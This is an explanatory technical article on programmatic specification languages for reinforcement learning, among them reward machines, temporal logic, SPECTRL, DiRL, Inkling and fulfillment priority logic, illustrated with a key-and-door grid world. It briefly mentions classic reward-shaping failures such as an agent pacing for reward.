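# Programmatic and domain-specific specification languages for reinforcement learning tasks

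## Programs that tell a learning agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm, a game character or a simulated car, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The rule that assigns numerical rewards, called the reward function, is usually a short piece of ordinary code that somebody has to write and that the agent can query but not read. With a specification language, a person instead states the task in a more structured, formal language, and software derives a reward, a learning problem or a constraint on behavior from that statement.

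### The learning problem

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1 and usually just below it. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state. The sequence of states and actions from one run is a trajectory. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which in current practice is usually a neural network. The return is the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which the agent must find without knowing $P$ in advance.

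"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A Markov reward depends only on the current step.

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Such a sparse reward is hard to learn from because an agent that begins by acting at random may run for a very long time before it earns its first 1, and until then the reward gives it no basis for preferring one policy to another. Practitioners therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. As Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, reward then both defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it.

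Rewards meant to guide an agent to a goal can keep it from getting there. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a row of states leading to a goal worth 100, where the agent loses 1 for every step before the goal. To guide the agent, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent that paces back and forth gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, pacing forever earns more than collecting the 100. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. DeepMind (2020) calls such behavior specification gaming and attributes it to the task specification, since the learning algorithm worked correctly.

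Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, roughly a guess at how promising the state is, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In Klassen's row, a step back now loses the same 3 that a step forward gained, so the agent no longer gains by pacing. Shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The theorem doesn't show how to find a good $\Phi$, however. The ideal choice is the true value of each state under the best policy, which is more or less what the agent is trying to learn.

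### Two keys, a door and some lava

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents MiniGrid, a widely used library of small grid worlds. One of them, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* environment, shows these difficulties on a small scale. The agent can turn, move forward, pick up an object and open a door. It has to fetch a key, unlock the door and reach a green goal square. It receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The foundation warns that the environment is difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is so sparse.

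Consider a slightly richer version. Two keys lie in the first room, either of them opens the door, and the agent can carry both. The goal tile is in the second room. Some tiles are lava. The agent must pick up either key, unlock the door and reach the goal, without ever stepping on lava. An ordinary hand-made reward for this task might look as follows:

```python
def reward(event):
    if event == "stepped on lava":  return -1.0    # ends the episode
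    if event == "reached the goal": return +1.0    # ends the episode
    if event == "picked up a key":  return +0.1
    if event == "unlocked the door": return +0.2
    return -0.001                                  # any other step
```

The task as stated in English contains none of these numbers, and the author has to guess at least two of them.

One is the size of the lava penalty. The task forbids lava, but a reward function can only penalize it. Suppose that the agent sometimes slips, and that a shortcut past the lava in the second room saves 20 steps, which are worth 0.02 in reward. Falling in loses about 2, the difference between +1 and −1, so the best policy under this reward takes the shortcut whenever the risk of falling in is below about 1%. Published rewards for grid worlds use different penalties. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) uses a lava penalty as large as the goal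 reward, the same ratio as in the code above. In MiniGrid's default reward, which *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, lava ends the episode with zero reward, just as running out of time does. With a limit of 1,000 steps, that default would make the same shortcut worth taking at a risk of up to nearly 2%.

The other is the bonus for a key. With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.001 per step, a second key is worth a detour of up to about 100 steps, so the best policy will often collect both keys although the task requires only one. The author can fix this by rewarding only the first key, but must still choose the size of the bonus, and can only find out whether 0.1 speeds up learning by training an agent.

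Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple grid world, where the agent had to keep itself fed but could eat only when it was not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the policy that was best under the expert's reward function differed significantly from what the expert wanted. The experts tended to reward each situation according to how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. The study was small and used only one toy world, but one would expect experts to find reward design easier in such a simple setting.

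### Tasks that need a memory

The hand-made reward above can at least be Markov, because the state includes which keys the agent holds and whether the door is open. In many tasks, the state doesn't record what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with p at the left end and q at the right, and must reach q and then p. In the middle cell, the agent should go right if it has not yet been to q and left if it has, but the state is the same in both cases. A Markov reward must therefore give the same value for the step from the middle to p whether or not the agent has been to q. If it gives 1 only for reaching p, the best policy is to go straight to p and skip q. If it also gives 1 for reaching q, the agent can move back and forth between q and the middle and collect that reward repeatedly.

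Adding one bit to the state, to record whether the agent has visited q, fixes this. The bit splits the middle cell into a "before" and an "after" version, and an ordinary reward on the enlarged state can then reward reaching p only when the bit is on. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) use a robot version of the same task in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Their language, built from operators such as "achieve" and "ensuring", adds the memory automatically.

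Other tasks have the same problem as the corridor. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks if the set of states stays fixed. Their plainest example is a grid world in which the agent may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. A case with two states and two actions illustrates the reason. Suppose the task is to use a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that use the same action twice are optimal too. For finite environments with known transition probabilities, Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work with exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks in three further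 classes, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

### From formulas to reward machines

Adding bits by hand soon becomes tedious, but a compiler can do it automatically. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small language for one kind of problem, as regular expressions are for patterns in text. Its syntax determines which strings are valid programs, and its semantics gives each program a meaning. In a task language, that meaning is typically a function that maps trajectories to true or false, or to a number. A compiler translates the program into a reward or a complete learning problem that a standard algorithm can use.

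The smallest parts of most task languages are predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a state, such as "the door is open". A typical syntax rule lets the user join two predicates with "or". The matching semantic rule makes the result true in a state exactly when at least one of the two is true there.

A predicate concerns a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators for time, and in its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), the two most useful ones are "eventually", written ◇, and "always", written □. The key-and-door task becomes

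◇((key1 ∨ key2) ∧ ◇(door ∧ ◇goal)) ∧ □¬lava

The formula requires that the agent has either key at some point, the door is open at that point or later, the agent is at the goal after that, and the agent is never on lava. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Writing the formula doesn't require guessing any numbers.

To track such a formula during a run, software can use a finite automaton: a fixed, finite set of states with a rule that moves from one to another as events arrive. An automaton has no memory except for the state it is in, and for the corridor that is enough, since "not yet at q" and "has been at q" are two states. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach rewards to this device. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events from the environment and emits a reward at each step. (In the general definition it emits a whole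 reward function, which the agent uses for that step.) For the key-and-door task, four lines suffice:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | key1 or key2 | has key | 0 |
| has key | door open | door open | 0 |
| door open | goal | finished | 1 |
| any of the above | lava | failed | 0 |

On any other event, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. Someone must also supply a separate labelling function to detect the events.

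The reward may depend on history in terms of the environment state alone, but it is Markov when the agent's state is the pair (environment state, machine state), so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply. The agent also has access to the task's three-stage structure, which a black-box reward would hide. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this structure to split the problem into parts, generate shaping rewards automatically, and learn more from each experience. For example, after a step taken without a key, the learner can compute the reward the machine would have given for the same step with a key, and learn from that too.

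*LTL and Beyond* (2019) proposes reward machines as a normal form into which software can compile specifications written in LTL and other formal languages. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it can distinguish only those histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It therefore cannot base a reward on an unbounded count of the agent's visits to a state.

The discount factor causes a subtler problem. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in some environments, no discounted reward machine written without knowing the transition probabilities is guaranteed to work, even for the task "eventually reach b". For any such machine, there are transition probabilities under which a policy can maximize the reward without maximizing the chance of reaching b. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so a fast, risky route can score higher than a slow,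 certain one. Suppose that in the key-and-door world a safe route takes 40 steps and always succeeds, while a route along the lava takes 10 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe route is worth about 0.67 and the risky one about 0.72. The agent therefore takes the risky route, although the safe one is more likely to satisfy the formula.

### What a task program can describe

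Task languages differ most in which part of the learning problem the program describes. In one group, which includes LTL, the program defines when the task is done. For the key-and-door world, it would list a key, the door and the goal in that order and forbid lava throughout, and a compiler would derive the rewards from it.

In a second group, the program specifies the reward for each event. Reward machines do this with an automaton. Reward programs are closer to ordinary code and can read the whole trajectory so far, so they can also count. The two groups overlap. The machine in the table gives a reward of 1 at the end and 0 everywhere else, so it effectively specifies when the task is done.

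A program can also describe how the agent may behave. For example, the program "go to a key, then to the door, then to the goal" can leave the agent to learn which key to choose and how to walk to each place. Such a program narrows the set of policies that the agent searches, and the reward may still come from outside the program.

Fourth, a program can describe the world in which the agent trains. It might place the two keys at random in the first room and scatter lava between the door and the goal, so that each episode starts from a new layout. Varying the layout can change what the agent learns even if the reward stays the same, because an agent trained on a single layout could succeed by memorizing one safe path without learning to avoid lava.

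## Task languages built from achieve, ensuring, sequence and choice

Jothimurugan and colleagues presented SPECTRL, the language that uses "achieve" and "ensuring", at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. A SPECTRL program defines when a task is done. The design is based on the observation that people who set a robot a task usually have a sequence of steps in mind, such as flying to a place, taking a photograph there and flying back. The user writes down the steps and the restrictions on them, and the robot learns the movements through reinforcement learning.

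### Grammar and meaning

The user first defines atomic predicates, which can test anything about a state. Two rules then generate every program in the language:

```
b ::= p | (b ∧ b) | (b ∨ b)
φ ::= achieve b | φ ensuring b | φ ; φ | φ or φ
```

Here p is an atomic predicate, b is a predicate and φ is a complete specification. The vertical bars separate the permitted forms. The key-and-door task takes one line:

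```
(achieve (key1 ∨ key2) ; achieve door ; achieve goal) ensuring off_lava
```

The grammar has no "not", so the user defines `off_lava` directly as an atomic predicate. The parentheses matter because if `ensuring off_lava` applied only to `achieve goal`, the specification would allow the agent onto lava until the door was open.

Every SPECTRL program gives a run both a truth value and a number, here called its score, which is positive exactly when the run satisfies the program. The user must also supply a score for each atomic predicate that is positive when the predicate is true and negative or zero when it is false. This score should rise as the predicate comes closer to being true or holds by a wider margin. Jothimurugan and colleagues use 1 minus the distance to x for "reach x", and the distance to O for "avoid O". For "holding key 1", a user could choose 1 if the agent has the key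 and otherwise minus the number of squares to it. Joining two predicates with ∧ gives the lower of their scores, and joining them with ∨ gives the higher.

| Program | True of a run when | Score of the run |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true in at least one state | the highest score of b in any state |
| φ ensuring b | φ is true of the run and b is true in every state | the lower of φ's score and the lowest score of b in any state |
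| φ₁ ; φ₂ | some cut divides the run so that φ₁ is true of the first part and φ₂ of the second | the value of the best cut, where a cut is worth the lower of its two parts' scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | at least one of them is true | the higher of the two scores |

In symbols, if $[\phi](\zeta)$ is the score of the run $\zeta$ and $\zeta_{i:j}$ is the part from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$, a sequence scores

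$$[\phi_1;\phi_2](\zeta) = \max_{i<t}\ \min\{[\phi_1](\zeta_{0:i}),\ [\phi_2](\zeta_{i:t})\}.$$

A run of $t$ steps passes through the states $s_0$ to $s_t$, and the definitions test all of them except the last. The two parts of a sequence therefore share no tested state, so a single state can't complete both parts at once. The temporal-logic formula ◇(q ∧ ◇p) allows this, for example where the regions around q and p overlap.

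### One run, scored by hand

This example uses the program `(achieve reach_q ; achieve reach_p) ensuring avoid_O` and a run with four tested states. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

| State | reach q | reach p | distance from obstacle O |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| $s_1$ | 0.4 | −2 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| $s_3$ | −3 | 0.7 | 1 |

There are three places to cut the run. With a cut after $s_0$, the best score for q in the first part is −2 and the best score for p in the second part is 0.7, so the cut scores −2. With a cut after $s_1$, the two scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the cut scores 0.4. A cut after $s_2$ also scores 0.4. The sequence takes the highest of these scores, 0.4. The smallest distance from the obstacle is 0.3, so the whole program scores 0.3, and the run satisfies it. If the program required p first and then q, the best cut would score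 only −2, and the run would fail.

The example also shows a weakness of scoring with minimums. The obstacle now sets the score, so the agent gains nothing by going closer to q or p unless it also stays farther from the obstacle. The minimum also compares quantities in different units, so if a program limits both fuel and distance, a liter counts as much as a meter unless the user rescales one of them. SPECTRL users don't have to choose bonuses and penalties, but they still have to make some choices of scale when they define predicates.

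### The task monitor

If this score were used directly as the reward, the agent would lack the memory that the corridor example requires. The agent also couldn't tell which cut was best until the run was finished.

The SPECTRL compiler solves both with a task monitor, an automaton that records which subtasks the agent has completed and how well the constraints have held. Unlike a reward machine, it has registers that store real numbers. For "reach q, then p, while avoiding O and keeping some fuel", the monitor has four states: q not yet reached, q reached, an intermediate state where the monitor has confirmed that the constraints have held so far, and p reached. It also has four registers. The first two store the scores for q and p, each recorded at the moment the agent counts that goal as reached. The other two store the lowest obstacle distance and the lowest fuel level so far. If the run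 ends in the last monitor state, the reward is the minimum of the four registers.

The monitor is nondeterministic, so several transitions can be available at once. In the run above, the agent is close enough to q at $s_1$ to count it as reached, with a score of 0.4, but it could also wait in case the next state brings it closer. SPECTRL leaves this decision to the policy, which at every step outputs both an ordinary action, such as a velocity, and a choice among the monitor's available transitions. The same mechanism handles `or`. For `achieve key1 or achieve key2`, the monitor branches at the start, and the agent commits to a branch by taking the transition into it.

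In the resulting augmented decision process, each state consists of an environment state, a monitor state and register values, and each action pairs an ordinary action with a monitor transition. The environment still moves with its original probabilities, and the chosen transition determines the new monitor state and registers. Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a run satisfies the specification exactly when some choice of monitor transitions along it gives a positive reward. They train a separate small neural network for each monitor state, so the agent can behave differently before and after it reaches q. The trained policy still uses the monitor as its internal memory.

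### Two layers of shaping

The numerical scores, which replace a plain 1 or 0, are the first layer of reward shaping. But a run that never reaches a final monitor state gets a reward of minus infinity, however far it got, and on a long task nearly all early runs fail to reach one.

The second layer gives such runs partial credit. Let $\alpha$ measure how close the agent is to being able to leave its current monitor state, using the score of the easiest outgoing transition. Let $d$ be the length of the longest path from the start of the monitor to the state where the run ended, and $D$ the largest such length in the monitor. The user also supplies $C_u$, an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$, a lower bound on the reward of any run that finishes. An unfinished run then gets

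$$\max \alpha + 2C_u(d - D) + C_\ell,$$

where the maximum covers the time the agent spent in its last monitor state. A finished run keeps its original reward.

The formula sorts runs into score bands by the stage in which they end. Suppose the key-and-door monitor has four stages (no key, has key, door open, finished), with $C_u = 10$ and $C_\ell = -1$. A run that ends without a key scores between −71 and −51, depending on how close the agent came to one. A run that ends with a key but a closed door scores between −51 and −31, and one that ends with the door open but the task unfinished scores between −31 and −11. Every finished run scores above −1. The agent can therefore never improve its score by staying near a key when it could pick one up and move on.

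Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that if one run scores higher than another under the original reward, it also scores higher under the shaped reward. In a deterministic environment, where a policy always produces the same run from the same start, shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best. Among unfinished runs, one that ends deeper in the monitor scores at least as high as one that ends at a shallower depth.

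The guarantee is weaker in stochastic environments because a learner compares average rewards. Suppose one policy always opens the door but never reaches the goal, for a shaped reward of about −21. Another policy completes the task half the time, scoring 0.5, and fails to find a key the other half, scoring about −61. Its average is about −30, so the learner prefers the first policy, which never completes the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim the guarantee only for deterministic environments, but report that the shaping also worked well in their noisy ones.

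### Experiments in a plane with an obstacle

The main test used a simulated robot that moves in a plane with some random noise. It starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel, has 40 steps, and must avoid a square obstacle between (4, 4) and (6, 6). It uses more fuel when it moves faster or farther from the vertical axis. Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote seven specifications, all of which include the obstacle:

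1. Reach (5, 10).
2. Reach (5, 10) without running out of fuel.
3. Reach (5, 10), then return to (5, 0).
4. Reach either (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10).
5. Do task 3, then reach (10, 0).
6. Do task 5, then reach (10, 10).
7. Do task 6, then reach (0, 0).

The experiments trained policies with augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards those that raise the total reward. It needs only the total reward from each run, so it suits a reward that arrives at the end. There were three baselines. TLTL used the same learning algorithm, with the numerical score of a temporal-logic formula as the reward. The constrained cross-entropy method (CCE) is an algorithm for learning under constraints. The third baseline was SPECTRL without the second layer of shaping.

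SPECTRL came close to 100% success in all five training runs on the first five tasks, and in four out of five runs on the last two. CCE did worse once task 2 added a fuel limit to the obstacle. TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL on tasks 1, 3 and 4 in at least some runs, though it learned tasks 1 and 4 more slowly. CCE and TLTL both did poorly on tasks 5 to 7, where the right move at (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10). Task 3 doesn't require memory because the robot can go up one side of the obstacle and come down the other, which is probably how TLTL learned it. The second layer of shaping mattered most for the long sequences.

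The plotted learning curves exclude the best and worst of the five runs for each method and average the other three. For tasks 6 and 7, this probably removes the one run in which SPECTRL fell short, so the plots make training look more reliable than it was, though the text does report the failures. Five runs are also few for a method based on random search.

The TLTL and CCE baselines used a single network that took only the robot's position and fuel as input, while SPECTRL had a network for each stage and access to the current stage. So it is hard to tell how much of the gap on the long tasks comes from SPECTRL's rewards and how much from its memory. A baseline with the monitor's state as an extra input would have separated the two.

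In a smaller test, the agent had to move a cart to the right and back without letting the pole on it tip more than 12 degrees. The agent learned this faster with SPECTRL than with TLTL, and didn't learn it with CCE. Later work by the same group compiles SPECTRL programs into an abstract graph, so that an agent can learn each subtask separately.

### The limits of the grammar

The language has no loops, no conditionals and no way to describe a task that never ends. The monitor's graph has no cycles except transitions from a state back to itself, so every program passes through a finite number of stages and then stops. A user can't ask a robot to patrol between p and q forever, or to return to its charger whenever the battery runs low. A user who wants five visits to p has to write out all five, with a step away from p between them.

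The agent chooses which branch of an `or` to follow, so `or` is not a conditional either. If a lamp keeps one color for the whole run, an author can still express a condition on its color with `(achieve a ensuring lamp_red) or (achieve b ensuring lamp_green)`. This doesn't work if the lamp can change during the run.

These gaps matter less for runs of a fixed length. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) states a theorem that SPECTRL can express every property that depends only on the first $H$ steps of a run, for any fixed $H$. According to earlier work that the paper cites, these are the LTL properties that an agent can learn with a guarantee on the amount of experience it needs. The paper uses SPECTRL for a method that learns a policy together with a mathematical certificate, which gives a lower bound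 on the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

The proof lists every acceptable run. A "letter" records which atomic predicates are true at each step, so a run of $H$ steps becomes a word of $H$ letters. The program contains a sequence for each acceptable word, with one part per letter, and joins these sequences with `or`. With $k$ atomic predicates there are $2^k$ letters and $2^{kH}$ words. The key-and-door task has five predicates, so a limit of 40 steps gives $2^{200}$ words, or about $10^{60}$, and the program needs a sequence for every acceptable one.

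This method can be impractical even for a property of a single predicate. "The lamp is on at an even number of the 40 steps" has $2^{39}$ acceptable words, about 550 billion, although an automaton needs only two states to track whether the count is even. A much shorter SPECTRL program, with fewer than 2,000 `achieve` statements, splits the run in half, requires the counts in the two halves to be both even or both odd, and repeats the split until single steps remain. But an author has to find such a trick for each property, and the theorem doesn't show how.

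The proof also requires the first part of each sequence to concern the first step, the second part the second step, and so on. Under the 2019 definition, this works if the run has exactly $H$ tested states, because each of the $H$ parts needs its own state. Žikelić and colleagues define `achieve` as "at some time" in a run of any length and let neighboring parts share a state. Under their definition, the construction turns "p is true at the first step" into `achieve p`, which a run can also satisfy at a later step. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about fixed-length runs under the 2019 definition.

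### Goals in Microsoft's Inkling

A simpler language of the same kind found its way into a commercial product. Microsoft (2018) announced that it would acquire Bonsai, a startup with a platform for training controllers of industrial machines. As Project Bonsai, the platform was meant for engineers who know their machines well but have no background in AI. They described the training problem in a language named Inkling, in which a goal is a list of objectives. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, define five kinds:

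- `reach`: enter a target range as fast as possible.
- `drive`: enter a target range as fast as possible, then remain there as much as possible.
- `avoid`: keep out of a range.
- `minimize` and `maximize`: push a value as far down or up as possible.

A goal for an agent that must cross a room with lava might read:

```
goal (State: RoomState) {
    avoid Lava: State.lava_distance in Goal.RangeBelow(1)
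    reach Exit: State.exit_distance in Goal.RangeBelow(1)
}
```

Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1* applies this to a device that tilts a plate to balance a ball. The objectives are to avoid positions beyond 80% of the plate's radius and to drive the ball to the center. *Moab Tutorial 3* adds a hole to the plate, which requires one more `avoid` line in the goal. The user must also set the hole's size and position in the simulator. Some random starting positions start the ball over the hole or rolling towards it, so even a perfect controller can't succeed every time.

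The compiler translates each objective into temporal logic, builds an automaton from it, and derives a reward for every step. `avoid` becomes "always not in the range", and `drive` becomes "always eventually in the range". In a run with a fixed end, the `drive` formula is true whenever the ball is in the range at the last step, which is much weaker than requiring it to stay there. The reward compensates for this because the agent keeps earning it while it stays in the accepting state. SPECTRL can express "reach the center and stay until the end" exactly, as `achieve center ; (achieve anywhere ensuring center)`, where `anywhere` is always true. But fast and slow runs can satisfy a SPECTRL program equally well, whereas the definitions of `reach` and `drive` include speed.

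Inkling had no way to specify the order of goals. Zhao and Campos planned to add `then`, `until`, `and` and `or` in later versions, and gave translations for them. The key-and-door task does not need `then`, because the agent cannot get through the door without first fetching a key. The corridor task does need it, because the agent must visit q before p. Zhao and Campos also argue that SPECTRL's task monitor can become very complicated when the specification is complex, which is one reason they used a different automaton. Their five objectives avoid much of that complexity, mainly because they can express fewer tasks.

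Microsoft laid off a team of about 100 people that it called Project Bonsai internally, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023). CoinDesk's *Microsoft Disbands Industrial Metaverse Project* (2023) adds that the company wanted to favor projects that would earn money sooner. Both articles relied on a report in The Information. By October 2023, Microsoft had shut Bonsai down, according to Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (2023). Nothing in these reports suggests that the goal language was to blame.

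### Ranking objectives with fulfillment priority logic

SPECTRL and Inkling have no operator for saying that one objective matters more than another. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, propose a language for this purpose. Its basic values are fulfillments, numbers from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). A program combines them with "and", "or", "not" and a priority offset:

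```
φ ::= f | φ ∧ᵖ φ | φ ∨ᵖ φ | ¬φ | [φ]δ
```

"And" is a power mean, $\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^p\right)^{1/p}$, with $p$ at most 0. At $p = 0$ it is the geometric mean, at −1 the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. All of these are pulled down by the worst-fulfilled objective, but unlike the minimum they also reward progress on the others. They limit how badly any objective can do, too. If two objectives combine to 0.9 with $p = -2$, each must be at least 0.82. (The paper gives 0.38 for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

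A positive offset δ replaces a fulfillment $u$ with $(u + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$. This makes an objective count as more fulfilled than it is, so the learner gains more by improving the others first. Suppose a spacecraft's nearness to its landing pad and its fuel economy are both 0.2, and fuel has an offset of 0.5. Raising nearness by 0.1 increases their geometric mean by about 0.07, while the same gain in fuel economy adds only about 0.02. For a lunar lander, El Mabsout and colleagues gave no offset to being near the pad, an offset of 0.1 to precise position, leg contact and landing, and 0.5 to saving fuel.

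The learner separately estimates each objective's expected discounted future fulfillment, rescales the estimates to lie between 0 and 1, and then combines them with the formula. This lets an agent neglect one objective for a while if that increases fulfillment later. However, the author can't specify "first q, then p", because the offsets rank objectives only by importance. A formula also can't strictly forbid lava, since a gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on another.

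In tests with ten random seeds, the accompanying algorithm reached the target score in the lunar lander after 20,000 steps. CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed to learn from little data, took 36,000 steps, and DDPG, the older algorithm that the new one extends, took 128,000. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained without the logic often stood still, which earned about 1,000 points under the standard reward. The formula required every limb to move forward, so it gave standing still a fulfillment of almost zero. After 48,000 steps, agents trained with the formula averaged 2,289 points on the standard reward, while those trained without it averaged 750. Some of that gain may come from the new objectives, such as a separate speed for each limb, rather than from the way the logic combines them. El Mabsout and colleagues also report that, after long training, their algorithm performs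 worse than its competitors, and that overestimating one objective's future fulfillment can disrupt the priorities among objectives.

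## Learning one subtask at a time from the specification

After each run, the SPECTRL learner uses a single number to adjust the networks for every stage of the task. If a run fails at the fifth of seven stages, that number gives little indication of which network to change. Jothimurugan points out that most other methods for continuous states train one network for the whole task, and the experience they need grows rapidly with the size of the specification. But the program already shows where the task divides into subtasks. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) presents DiRL, an algorithm that trains a separate policy for each subtask and searches for the sequence of subtasks most likely to succeed.

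### From program to graph

DiRL first compiles the program into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a set of states to reach, and each edge is a subtask: get from one set to the next without breaking a safety condition. (Later papers, including *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), call this a reach-avoid task.) The graph has one start vertex, one or more final vertices and no cycles. Each operator has its own construction:

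- `achieve b` produces two vertices, the start and the set of states where b is true, with one edge between them.
- `φ ensuring b` keeps the graph of φ, but every edge now allows only runs in which b stays true. States where b is false also drop out of the sets to be reached.
- `φ₁ ; φ₂` removes the start vertex of φ₂. Every final vertex of φ₁ gets an edge to each vertex that came directly after the removed one.
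- `φ₁ or φ₂` merges the two start vertices, so the graph branches there.

Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that a run satisfies the program exactly when it follows some path from the start to a final vertex and respects each edge's safety condition along the way. The graph has at most one more vertex than the program has operators, but the number of edges can grow faster. For example, a choice among ten places followed by a choice among ten others gives 21 vertices and 110 edges, and DiRL may have to train a policy for each edge.

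Two programs that accept the same runs can have different graphs. In the key-and-door task, `achieve (key1 ∨ key2)` produces a single vertex for "has a key", and one policy must learn which key to fetch. With the `or` operator, each key gets its own vertex, and the search can compare them:

```
((achieve key1 or achieve key2) ; achieve door ; achieve goal) ensuring off_lava
```

This graph has five edges: from the start to each key, from each key to the door, and from the door to the goal.

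### Searching and training together

The simplest plan would be to train a policy for each of the five edges, measure how often each one succeeds, and then look for the best path, but this can waste training on routes that the agent will never use. The policies may also fail when the agent runs them in sequence. For example, the policy for "key 2 to door" may fail if the states it practices from differ from those in which the agent actually picks up key 2.

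DiRL therefore trains policies during the search. The search follows Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which always processes next the unprocessed vertex closest to the start.

1. Among the unprocessed vertices, take the one with the cheapest known path from the start. The first is the start itself, at a cost of 0.
2. If this vertex is final, stop and return the policies along its path.
3. Otherwise, run the policies along that path repeatedly and collect the states in which the agent arrives at the vertex.
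4. For each outgoing edge, train a policy from those states with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Estimate the probability $p$ that each new policy completes its subtask safely, set the cost of the edge to $-\log p$, and return to step 1.

The edge costs use a logarithm because success probabilities multiply along a path, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm adds costs. The path with the lowest sum of $-\log p$ has the highest product of probabilities. The costs are also never negative, which the algorithm requires.

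In step 4, the basic reward is 1 for completing the subtask and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues used a shaped reward that gives the agent, at each time step, the score of the predicate it is trying to make true, plus the score of the safety predicate whenever that is negative. The finished policy runs the first edge's policy until the agent reaches the next vertex, then switches to the second, and so on, keeping track only of its place on the path.

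### The key-and-door task, step by step

Suppose that training would produce these success probabilities, and that for now they don't depend on the route the agent took:

| Subtask | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start to key 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| start to key 2 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| key 1 to door | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| key 2 to door | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| door to goal | 0.95 | 0.051 |

A greedy learner would choose key 1, the easier first step, and finish the task with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.43.

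DiRL also processes key 1 before key 2. It first trains the two policies that leave the start. Key 1 is nearest, at a distance of 0.105, so DiRL trains the policy from there to the door, which puts the door at a distance of 0.799. Key 2, at 0.223, is now the nearest unprocessed vertex, so DiRL trains the policy from key 2 to the door and finds a shorter route, at 0.329. It then processes the door, trains the last policy from the states the agent reaches there via key 2, and reaches the goal at a total distance of 0.380. This corresponds to a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68.

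Here DiRL trained all five policies. If the agent could reach key 2 only 40% of the time, the search would get to the goal through key 1, with a 43% chance of success, before it processed key 2. It would then never train the policy from key 2 to the door, and wouldn't need to, because no route through key 2 could succeed more than 40% of the time.

### What the path cost guarantees

Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that if a path $\rho$ has cost $c(\rho)$, the policy that follows it satisfies the specification with probability at least $e^{-c(\rho)}$. The subtasks don't need to be independent, because DiRL measures each policy on the states that the earlier policies produce when they succeed. This makes $e^{-c(\rho)}$ a product of conditional probabilities.

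The result is a lower bound because a run can satisfy the specification in ways that the product leaves out. An agent on its way to key 2 might pick up key 1 by accident and still open the door and reach the goal. The theorem is about the true probabilities, which DiRL only estimates from sample runs.

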